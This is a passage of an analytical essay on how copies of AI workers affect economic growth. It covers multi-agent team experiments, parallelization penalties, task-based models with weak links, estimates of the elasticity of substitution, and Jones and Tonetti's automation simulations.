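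Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the earlier round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% still means a failed task, since a person has to find and fix the remaining faults. They had also removed one task, making basic charts, because a model could already do it acceptably most of the time. Adding copies increases usable output for work of that kind, but for the other tasks each additional copy also adds work for a human reviewer.

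### Experiments with teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed controlled comparison of teams and single agents. Each agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search. The researchers, based at Google and MIT, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with nine models from three developers and teams of up to four agents. In some teams the agents worked separately and a final step combined their results. In others they reported to a manager, talked to each other freely, or did both. Tools and instructions were the same throughout, and single agents got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone.

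| Type of task | Success of a single agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Step-by-step planning in a game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

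The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but some of the gains and losses were large. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news, another can read company filings, and a third can study operations, while a manager combines the results. The planning task required crafting objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. One team had an agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory, and a third do the crafting, even though the first two jobs took no effort and the third agent could see everything it needed.

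Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's cases. This fits the conformity arithmetic and suggests that teams could become less useful as individual models improve. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but explained only a little over a third of the variation in success. The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

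With the added work of coordination, teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Agents that had no contact with each other generated 17 times as much error-related extra work as a single agent, while teams with a manager generated about four times as much. These figures for extra work measure effort spent during the task. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

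Positive results elsewhere often come from comparing a team with a single answer from one model, although the team uses far more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also make several attempts. Discussion cannot add information if every agent has seen the same evidence. It could help when each agent has different evidence, but the agents still have to share it and combine it correctly. In the audit's experiment with evidence split among agents, the debating agents did worse than random guessing among four options.

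Neither study measures λ directly. Kim and colleagues roughly fixed the amount of computing and asked how best to divide it, whereas an economy that builds more AI workers also builds more chips. Experiments that enlarge the team come closer, and most of them find losses:

- In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents, and larger teams used more per agent as well as in total.
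- *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled its teams from 10 agents to 20. Most models completed more tasks, but efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini, because agents struggled to handle requests and submit finished work on time.
- *Silo-Bench* (2026) tried teams of 2 to 100 agents with up to 100 rounds of messages. Coordination among 50 or more was largely beyond the models, though each set-up ran only once.

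Output also depends on the kind of coordination a task requires. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams earned only about 6% of the available score at every difficulty level. They did comparatively well on handovers, in which one agent starts a job and another finishes it later. On joint construction projects, every model except one collected at most 2% of the possible reward. Much of an economy already works through handovers. For example, a mill doesn't need to be in constant contact with the baker who buys its flour.

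### Why copies might coordinate better than people

These experiments mostly put models trained to work alone into teams. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI systems able to do any human job would have large advantages as a group. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

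A company that runs thousands of copies of an AI system could spend far more on training it than on training any one employee, because it pays for the training once and every copy benefits. It could also copy a team known to work well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of an AI chief executive could review every product and every line of code, while a human chief executive sees filtered reports. Those copies could then pass what they learn to a central system, which could send out new specialised copies with the combined knowledge. Copies might also exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting everything into words, which would eliminate most misunderstandings.

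Several of Becker and Murphy's coordination costs would shrink in such a firm. Copies that share the firm's goals have no reason to shirk or to hold out for a larger share, and a copied team has already learned to work together. But these benefits depend on abilities that the tested systems mostly lacked. The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* often failed to collaborate even though helping had no downside for them. One of them, OpenAI's o3, used 27 market terms per thousand words, so it seems to have been bargaining when it had no need to.

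Shared memory also makes the problem of shared errors worse. If every copy learns from the same central system, r rises, and a false lesson spreads as quickly as a true one. In his essay, Patel acknowledges a related danger, that a very large firm's internal plans could drift away from what customers want, and relies on profits and losses to correct this. He also expects a wider gap between AI managers who know everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing.

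### What the penalty does to growth

With a parallelization penalty, the production function of the example economy becomes

Y = A × K^α × (n^λ)^(1−α)

Capital has an exponent of 0.4. If λ is 0.8, the number of AI workers has an exponent of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The two exponents add up to 0.88, so doubling both machines and AI workers raises output by 84%. In the baseline they added up to 1, so reinvestment alone could sustain growth forever. With a sum of 0.88, each round of investment yields slightly less than the last, and growth without new technology eventually fades.

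With steady technical progress, growth settles at a constant rate. Call it g, and suppose the price of an AI worker stays the same. Wealth and output both grow at g in the long run, so g must equal the growth of TFP plus 0.88 × g. Solving for g gives

g = TFP growth / (1 − 0.88)

TFP growth of 1% a year thus produces output growth of about 8%. The result is very sensitive to λ.

| λ | Sum of exponents | Long-run growth with 1% technical progress |
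|---|---|---|
| 0 (extra copies add nothing) | 0.40 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 8.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.00 | no steady rate; growth keeps rising |

The formula no longer includes the saving rate or the price of an AI worker, but both still affect how long the economy takes to approach its long-run growth rate. Assume that the penalty applies to growth beyond the present 100 workers, investors divide the initial wealth of 300 in the best way, and human workers are again left out. If an AI worker costs one year of a person's output, output grows by 2% a year at first and by only 3.4% after thirty years. At a tenth of that price, growth starts at 13% and is still about 11% after thirty years. In both cases, the long-run rate of 8% is a poor forecast for the next few decades.

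Falling prices for AI workers can outweigh the penalty. With λ at 0.8, every 1% annual fall in the price of an AI worker adds about four percentage points to long-run growth, because the same savings buy more copies and the extra output pays for still more. A 5% annual fall would raise growth from 8% to nearly 30%. Computing hardware prices have fallen much faster than that, so a penalty of this size rules out explosive growth only if AI workers nearly stop getting cheaper.

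### Copying whole firms

The table above treats all the copies in the economy as one team. A natural reply is that they could work in separate firms, since investors can build a second firm like the first once the first reaches its best size. This is the replication argument applied to organisations.

Suppose a job needs a team of eight copies and λ is 0.8 within the team. The eight do the work of 5.3, so each is 66% as productive as it would be alone. A million copies in 125,000 such teams do the work of 660,000, compared with 63,000 if they all worked together. The percentage lost stays the same as more teams are added. It has the same effect as a one-off increase of about 50% in the price of an AI worker. In the baseline economy with AI workers priced at a tenth of a year's output, this lowers growth from 21% to 15%.

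Human firms can't easily copy themselves. Patel's essay quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that corporations consist of people, who are not interchangeable, so a firm cannot reproduce its culture or even preserve it for long. A firm made of software could copy its staff along with their habits and working relationships.

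The reply is convincing for goods and services sold by the unit, such as tax returns or haircuts, as long as the new firm also gets its own premises, equipment and suppliers. Becker and Murphy's idea of a team complicates it somewhat, because their teams extend across company boundaries. Making even a pencil takes many firms, and a cloned pencil maker adds little unless somebody also expands the supply of wood and graphite. Prices coordinate much of the work between firms without a manager, and an investor can copy the suppliers too.

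Cloned firms would still share errors. If a thousand banks run on copies of the same system, they may all misjudge the same kind of loan, and comparing their results won't reveal the mistake because none of them did anything different. Branwen's remedy, selecting firms by their profits and losses, works only if the firms differ somewhat, and copying removes those differences.

Some work also has to be done by a single team. A second team that designs the same aircraft engine produces nothing new, and splitting the original team may make the design worse. If a quarter of all AI labour is of this kind, with λ at 0.8, and copied firms do the rest with no further loss, the exponents add up to 0.97. Technical progress of 1% a year then supports long-run growth of about 33% a year, four times the rate in an economy where the penalty applies to all work.

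## When copies can do only some of the tasks

A team of copies adds less than you would expect from its size if people still have to do part of the job, however well the copies work together. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones noted in a talk ten years later that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and doing it faster can make the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects Uber drivers to do worse, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

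The baseline calculation treated every worker like the driver. To treat some of them like the radiologist, economists break work down into tasks.

### The task model

In a task model, an economy makes its output from many tasks, and people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a two-layer version in which people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task. Suppose a machine worth 3 units of output can do as much welding as one person. Capital in the example economy earns 13.3% a year, so the machine costs 0.40 a year to use. A welder costs 0.60, so the firm uses the machine. If it needed two such machines to replace one welder, they would cost 0.80 and the welder would keep the job.

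Substitution between tasks is much harder. A car factory can't make up for missing brakes by doing more welding. The elasticity σ now measures how easily the output of one task can replace the output of another, and Jones and Tonetti assume it is below 1. Every task is then essential, in the sense that total output stays finite even with unlimited output of every other task. They call such tasks weak links.

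To see how much a partial automation is worth, measure the output of each task relative to today's level, so that every amount starts at 1. Let X be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and Z the output of all the others. Total output Y then follows from

Y^(−p) = s × X^(−p) + (1 − s) × Z^(−p), with p = (1 − σ)/σ

where s is no longer the saving rate but the share of the economy's total costs that goes on the first group of tasks. Suppose AI does those tasks in unlimited amounts for free. Because p is positive, X^(−p) shrinks to zero as X grows. If nothing else changes, Z is still 1, so Y^(−p) = 1 − s. Solving for Y gives

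Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula is easiest to understand when σ is 0.5, because the exponent is then 1. A three-hour job might include one hour of paperwork. If the paperwork took no time, the job would take two hours and the same person could do 50% more jobs. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much a program can speed up when only part of it runs faster.

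Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the economy about 2% richer if σ is 0.5, and only about 0.9% richer if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider unlimited cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work. An unlimited supply would then raise output by 19% if σ is 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti print 18%), by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by 238% if σ is 0.75.

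| σ | Gain if cognitive work doubles | Gain if it rises tenfold | Gain if it is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 19% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 80% | 238% |
| 1 | 26% | 115% | no limit |

The choice of σ matters little if AI only doubles the amount of cognitive work, but it matters a great deal if AI multiplies it many times. When σ is 0.3, a tenfold increase in cognitive work brings nearly all of the possible gain in the economy's output, so a company that then ran a thousand times as many copies would add almost nothing more.

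### What the formula leaves fixed

Jones and Tonetti present these calculations as a warm-up, and the assumptions behind them are more restrictive than they look. The formula holds Z at 1, so the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing afterwards, and nobody builds more machines.

Relaxing both assumptions changes the result a lot. In the example economy, suppose half of the labour share, or 30% of all costs, goes to cognitive work. Once copies do that work, the 50 people who did it can join the 50 who do everything else. Later, investment raises the capital stock until it is again three times output.

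| σ | Output if nothing else changes | Output if displaced workers move | Output once capital has caught up too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 117 | 140 | 269 |
| 0.5 | 143 | 182 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 292 | 385 | 1,600 |

The last column gives a high estimate because it assumes that a displaced accountant is as good an electrician as anyone already in the trade, and that machines can do unlimited cognitive work. Still, a rise from 100 to 269 over 15 years would add 6.8 percentage points to annual growth, compared with 1 point for a rise to 117. A forecast that applies the formula over decades without allowing for job changes or new investment will be too low.

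### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, but people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so a larger share of spending goes to industries where productivity barely improves. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease, and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, connects it to automation. In the paper's model, the work people still do is expensive compared with the cheap, fast-growing output of machines.

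Suppose that machines in the example economy become ten times as productive at the tasks they already do but take over no new ones, and that σ is 0.5. Output rises by 56%. Capital's share of income falls from 40% to about 6%, because the work machines do is now so plentiful that an extra unit of it is worth little. Workers' total income rises from 60 to 146, although they are no better at their jobs, and capital owners' income falls from 40 to 10.

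The labour share has not changed in this way, and Aghion and colleagues explain why it need not. More and better machines lower capital's share of income, while the spread of machines to new tasks raises it. If these two effects roughly balance, the shares stay steady even as automation transforms the economy.

Automation also makes the remaining workers more productive, by concentrating them. When machines take over a task, the people who did it can move to the tasks that are left. If people do a fraction u of all tasks, the effective amount of labour in this model is proportional to

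L × (1/u)^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.3, halving u multiplies effective labour by 2.7. Fewer human tasks thus have the same effect as better workers.

### Three long-run cases

Where growth ends up depends on what happens to the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three possibilities.

| What happens to human tasks | Growth in the long run | Labour share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Some remain forever | Falls to the rate at which people get better at them | Rises towards 100% |
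| Machines can do all of them by some date | Keeps rising as machines improve | Falls towards zero |
| They shrink towards zero but never disappear | Depends on how fast they shrink | Can settle in between |

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades or longer, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. If people never hand such tasks over, growth eventually becomes very slow, no matter how good the machines get. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at a given task by only about 0.5% a year.

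Growth might not slow to a crawl for a long time, though. Suppose the permanent human tasks make up 5% of today's costs and σ is 0.3. Unlimited output from all other tasks would then multiply total output by 3.6. In the example economy, about eight of the 100 workers do the permanent human tasks today. If the other workers moved to these tasks too, output would rise by a further factor of 12, to about 43 times its starting level. An economy that took 50 years to approach this ceiling would grow by nearly 8% a year. So even if some work will always need people, growth could be fast for decades.

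The second case leads back to the baseline, where growth keeps rising if machines keep improving. If capital in the example economy initially grows by 21% a year and each unit becomes 2% more productive every year, capital's growth rate rises to 34% after twenty years. The rate never becomes infinite, because machine-made goods still take time to accumulate.

The third case is the hardest to predict. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over the same percentage of the remaining human tasks every year. People end up with a vanishing fraction of tasks, yet growth is steady and workers still receive about two thirds of all income, since their few tasks are essential and scarce. The formula for effective labour gives the growth rate:

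growth = (percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year) / (1 − σ)

With σ at 0.3, growth of 2% a year requires machines to take over 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth of 30% would require 21%, or about half of the remaining tasks every three years. At that pace, investors might not be able to build machines quickly enough. Aghion and colleagues note that if automation is too fast relative to investment, capital's share goes to 100% and the economy behaves as in the second case.

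The steady path also assumes that machines never get better at tasks they already do. In a second simulation, general technology improves by 2% a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep the labour share constant. Growth then accelerates. A stable labour share is therefore poor evidence that growth will stay at its current rate.

### Work that growth can do without

The first long-run case requires a task that machines cannot do and that the economy cannot outgrow. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates these two properties. *Bottleneck* work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. *Supplementary* work can stay the same size while the economy grows, and its value levels off. Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science, and that supplementary work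 includes hospitality, literature, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists.

Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that computing capacity grows without limit. He then shows that machines end up doing all the bottleneck work. Suppose instead that AI did half of it and people did the other half. As computing grew, only AI's half would expand, so each additional chip would add less to output than the last. Eventually, moving some chips to the human half would raise output, even if they were very inefficient at that work. This argument doesn't apply to supplementary work, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow, so people may keep some of it.

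Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing capacity. As in the baseline, people's wages can be no higher than the cost of replacing them with machines. Labour's share of income can be no higher than people's share of total computing capacity, counting their work as the amount of computing needed to match it. If the example economy had computing for 900 AI workers alongside its 100 people, labour would receive at most 10% of income.

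This usefully corrects the weak-link argument, which makes every task a bottleneck by assuming a σ below 1. Professional sport is on Jones and Tonetti's list of work that people may keep, but an economy can double in size without playing twice as many football matches. A task left to people is a bottleneck only if its price would keep rising as everything else became plentiful.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, point out that output can grow without limit even if AI can't do everything, as long as machines can do a set of tasks whose expansion is sufficient for growth. But they also argue that consumer demand gives reason to doubt Restrepo's constant returns. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on health care, entertainment and education. If they want human nurses, performers and teachers, work that looks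 supplementary today could become a bottleneck in a richer economy.

### How large is σ?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists and AI executives to how seriously economists take weak links. How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity σ. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, based largely on research on a different elasticity, the one between capital and labour as a whole.

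Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 in the Cobb–Douglas function. But the least precise estimates tended to be the largest, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish a noisy result if it was big enough to be statistically significant. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to studies with better methods and arrived at 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper bound was 0.6.

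The last step involves judgement, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge. The estimate of 0.3 depends on preferring comparisons of industries to comparisons of countries, and preferring studies that use data on the return to capital as well as on wages. Both preferences are reasonable. Jones and Tonetti also cite two recent studies with somewhat higher results: Young (2025) found 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) found 0.5 to 0.7. All of these values are below 1, but the gain from unlimited cognitive work rises from 19% at 0.3 to 158% at 0.7.

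These studies measure the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is higher than σ, the elasticity between a fixed set of tasks. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms shift some tasks to machines, and in the data this looks like easy substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti conclude that the published estimates are an upper limit on σ.

As further evidence, they cite computers' share of American business income, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown.

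Computers' falling share is good evidence that the elasticity (σ) is below 1, but weak evidence that it is as low as 0.3. If computing per unit of output rose a hundredfold while computers kept doing the same tasks, their share would fall from 4.3% to about 0.0001% with σ at 0.3, and to about 0.04% with σ at 0.5. Under the same assumptions, a fall to 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.93. The most likely reason the share fell so little is that firms kept finding new tasks for computers, which offset most of the decline. This offset matters at least as much as σ for forecasts about AI.

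Jerbashian (2024) provides direct evidence on the other side in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, which covers nine European countries from 1996 to 2020 and separates traditional capital from computing, communications and intellectual property. Traditional capital was a complement to labour, as in most other research, but the newer kinds together were substitutes for labour, with an elasticity above 1. AI systems resemble the newer kinds more than they resemble buildings or lorries, so the finding weakens the case for applying an average over all capital to AI. It doesn't refute a low σ between tasks, since this estimate too includes the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines.

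Firms can also get rid of a weak link by redesigning the product. The discussion under *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, an essay from January 2026, gives an example from car factories. Robots are bad at handling anything floppy, so people still have to handle wiring harnesses. For many high-voltage parts, makers of electric cars therefore use stamped or rigid conductors that machines can stack and bolt together. This removes the task of threading a flexible cable, so no robot has to learn it.

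An elasticity between 0.3 and 0.5 thus seems reasonable for estimating what AI adds over a few years, while firms are still organised much as they are now. Over several decades the set of human tasks will change, and a forecast has to allow for this either by modelling automation explicitly or by using a higher elasticity, but not both, because that would count the same adjustment twice.

### Automating only the making of machines

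If machines could build machines without human help, capital would compound on its own, however many nurses and teachers the economy still needed. Weak links in hospitals and schools might then not matter for growth. This is the most important objection to the weak-link argument, and Trammell and Korinek show that it is correct about capital.

Consumers would gain less. We calculated earlier that consumption in such an economy would grow about 8% a year, but that requires an elasticity of exactly 1 in consumer goods, and growth is much slower at lower values. People save 20 of the 100 units they produce, so consumption starts at 80. Suppose that everyone who made capital goods moves to the consumer sector, and that the number of machines there grows by 21% a year.

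| σ in consumer goods | Consumption after 10 years | After 30 years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 124 | 124 | 124 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 166 | 167 |
| 0.75 | 176 | 341 | 463 |
| 1 | 196 | 901 | none |

After 30 years the consumer sector has about 300 times as many machines as at the start. With σ at 0.3, people consume only 56% more than they did at the start, and they reached that level within the first ten years. Measured output could still rise quickly, because GDP includes new machines. But investors would have little reason to keep building machines that add almost nothing to what people can buy.

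The last row of the table is Trammell and Korinek's own case. They describe it as a possible extreme of a recent trend in which manufacturing has come to rely more on capital while services still need many workers. The case is probably too optimistic, since Gechert and colleagues firmly reject an elasticity of 1 for the economy as a whole.

*The economy is a graph not a pipeline* gives a more practical version of the objection. Its author, who has worked as a manufacturing engineer, disputes the claim that automating a fraction x of the economy can raise output by a factor of at most 1/(1−x), which is the formula for unlimited automation with σ at 0.5. The author thinks this claim wrongly treats the economy as a single production line whose parts must all grow in step, when factories can multiply without a matching increase in lawsuits or doctors' appointments. The author imagines a group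 of automated mines and factories that makes its own equipment and could keep growing as long as it had raw materials and could buy the few things it didn't make, such as semiconductors.

One commenter replied that nearly everything in a modern economy depends on nearly everything else within a few steps. Almost any machine needs steel, concrete and copper wire, either directly or through its inputs. The commenter argued that a separate core would have to make almost all of these staples as cheaply as the rest of the world does, so it would need to be at least as big as a large country's economy. The author conceded that the 1/(1−x) limit would apply at first, but expected it to stop applying once the automated factories could supply one another. The author also thought the core could be much smaller than today's manufacturing sector, which mostly makes consumer goods.

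In the task model, consider a core that makes 95% of its inputs by value and buys the other 5% from outside. If the supply of those purchases stays fixed, the core can grow to at most 3.6 times its original size when σ is 0.3, or 20 times when σ is 0.5. If outside suppliers can provide ten times as much, both limits rise tenfold. The core could also redesign its machines to use fewer bought-in parts, as the car makers did with their cables. It escapes the limit only when it no longer needs any essential input from outside, including human work to install and repair its machines.

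Whether AI can close those last gaps is an engineering question. The author's test is whether AI can design industrial machinery and fix faults on production lines as reliably as it writes software. In January 2026, the author judged that language models could not yet design anything mechanical. Even a complete core would not remove the limits on consumption of anything that still needs human work. It could make cars, appliances and building materials very cheap, but a family that wanted a human teacher for its children would still have to hire one.

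## What past automation implies about the pace

Whether people keep 5% of tasks forever or none makes an enormous difference to long-run growth, but a much smaller one to growth in 2040. Over a few decades, how fast machines take over the remaining tasks matters more. Jones and Tonetti estimated this pace from American data and used it to simulate the future.

Jones and Tonetti have revised the numbers in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) several times. The latest version appeared on 23 November as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. The figures below come from version 0.4, dated 29 March, unless another date is given, and some may have changed in the November version.

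### Where the gains from automation come from

A firm that pays a welder 0.60 a year switches to a machine once the machine can do the same work for 0.60, so it saves nothing at first. If the machine then gets 3.6% better every year, the same welding costs 0.42 a year ten years after the switch.

Jones and Tonetti prove that this holds for a whole economy if automation proceeds smoothly. The act of switching adds nothing to TFP. Automation pays because it moves a task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Their central equation is

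TFP growth = b + α × (m − h)

where m is the yearly rate at which machines get better at a given task and h is the rate at which people do. The term b combines h with every other source of productivity growth, such as better products. Machines' lead over people, m − h, counts only for the part of the economy that machines already run, so it is multiplied by capital's share of income, α. With α at 0.4, as in the example economy, and b at zero, a lead of 3 points makes TFP grow by 1.2% a year.

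National accounts contain TFP growth and α but neither m nor h. Jones and Tonetti work them out in four steps, shown here for American private business from 1950 to 2023:

1. They calculate how fast the contribution of each worker grew, using output per worker and the labour share. The answer is 2.3% a year.
2. They subtract the effect of concentrating people on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect adds x/(1−σ) to growth. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it comes to 2.4%.
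3. The remainder is b, which is about −0.1%.
4. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and α averaged 0.35, so machines' lead must have been about (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35. Without rounding, Jones and Tonetti get 3.6 points a year.

The third step, surprisingly, implies that people have barely improved at any given task in seventy years. Jones and Tonetti point out that the official statistics already count better schooling separately. They also doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, is much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950 was. Alternatively, people may have improved while the economy got worse at putting workers and machines where they were most useful.

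For the second step, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over first use at least as much labour, on average, as the ones left to people. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, machines took over long calculations early, though these had taken clerks many hours, while robots still struggle to walk across a cluttered room, which people do easily. If the assumption is right, machines' true lead is at least 3.6 points. If firms instead automated tasks that used little labour, they freed fewer people for other work, and the lead could be smaller.

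In the accounts, the productivity of capital across the whole economy fell by 1% a year, even though machines improved a great deal over the period. The task model can explain this fall, because firms were spreading their machines over more and more tasks and had less equipment for each one.

### Counting automated tasks with ChatGPT

The least certain number in the calculation is x, because no statistical agency records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but decided instead to use Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports.

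The tool first listed 100 or 150 essential tasks for each industry. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that the industry already needed in the mid-twentieth century. The tool then estimated, for a series of years, how far machines had taken over each task. The average automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. People's share therefore fell from 67% to 19%, or by an average of 1.7% a year.

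This measurement is rough, as the published instructions show. The prompt for the car industry includes an instruction to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably left over from the prompt for agriculture. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti warned that the ChatGPT estimates were the weak link in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

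The rule that every task must be an old one could also make automation look faster than it was. Many people now do work that hardly existed in 1950, such as maintaining computer networks. Jones and Tonetti treat such work as a new way of doing an old task. If it is better described as a new human task, people still do more than 19% of the total.

### Stopping automation in 1950

To estimate how much automation contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 but took over no new tasks, so people would still be doing the bookkeeping by hand. Capital's share of income, which actually rose to 42%, would have fallen to almost nothing because the machines' work would have become so plentiful and cheap. Further improvements would then have hardly mattered, and 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared.

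The exercise assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly even with no new tasks to use them on. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted, so the figure is better read as a measure of how much past growth relied on new uses for machines than as an estimate of what would have happened without them.

Across the industries studied, machines' lead ranges from 3.2 points a year in agriculture to 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. These results depend heavily on σ and even more on the automation rate.

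| Assumptions for private business | Machines' yearly lead over people | TFP growth lost if automation stops in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (main estimate) | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, half the measured automation | 0.1 points | not reported |

A loss of more than 100% means that TFP would have fallen.

The last row is the most worrying. If ChatGPT overstated the automation rate by a factor of two, machines' minimum lead over people falls to 0.1, and b rises from −0.1% to 1.1%. Nearly all TFP growth could then have come from better workers, better products or something else. Machines might still have improved much faster than people, since 0.1 is only a minimum, but the data would no longer be evidence of it.

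An error of that size is plausible. At half the measured rate, machines would have been doing 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, and it is hard to think of a test that would show which figure is right. Each tenth of a percentage point in x moves machines' lead by about 0.4 points. Economic history supports the general claim that growth came from giving machines new work much more than it supports the figure of 3 points a year.

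### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop for their forecasts. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. The first simulation assumes AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. The second assumes AI makes the whole economy behave like the American computer industry did between 1987 and 2017.

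| | AI continues the historical pattern | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| People's yearly improvement at a given task | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| σ between tasks | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of output invested | 20% | 20% |
| Depreciation | 5% | 5% |
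| Population growth | 1% | 1% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |

The investment and depreciation rates are the same as in the example economy. The 0.5% for human improvement is a guess, which Jones and Tonetti say they chose by introspection.

In the first simulation, growth speeds up, but so gradually that few people would notice. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth. Jones and Tonetti ran a variant for each of their three long-run cases, with 3% as the share of tasks people might keep forever. The three paths look the same for the first 75 years.

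In the second simulation, income is about 2.4 times its old trend by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth in the model feeds on itself so strongly that the equations stop working at that date. No real economy can have infinite income, so some limit outside the model would have to slow growth before then.

The dates in this simulation also need adjusting, because it starts in 2020 and income per person immediately grows at 4.2% a year, about twice the usual American rate. The time the weak links take to disappear is more useful than the dates. It is about 40 years, even with machines improving this fast. If the economy switched to this path in 2026, the equations would break down around 2066.

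A single number, Φ, determines which kind of path the economy follows. It measures how strongly extra output leads, through ideas and better machines, to still more output. If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is weaker than the last, and growth of income per person settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps rising until the equations break down. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the historical pattern and 2.06 for the computer industry.

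At 0.95 the formula gives long-run growth of 19% a year, which is remarkable for the cautious scenario. The economy approaches this rate extremely slowly, and the rate itself is fragile. At a Φ of 0.9 it would be 9%, and at 0.98 it would be 49%. Jones and Tonetti also give a shortcut for estimating Φ from data:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / growth of total output

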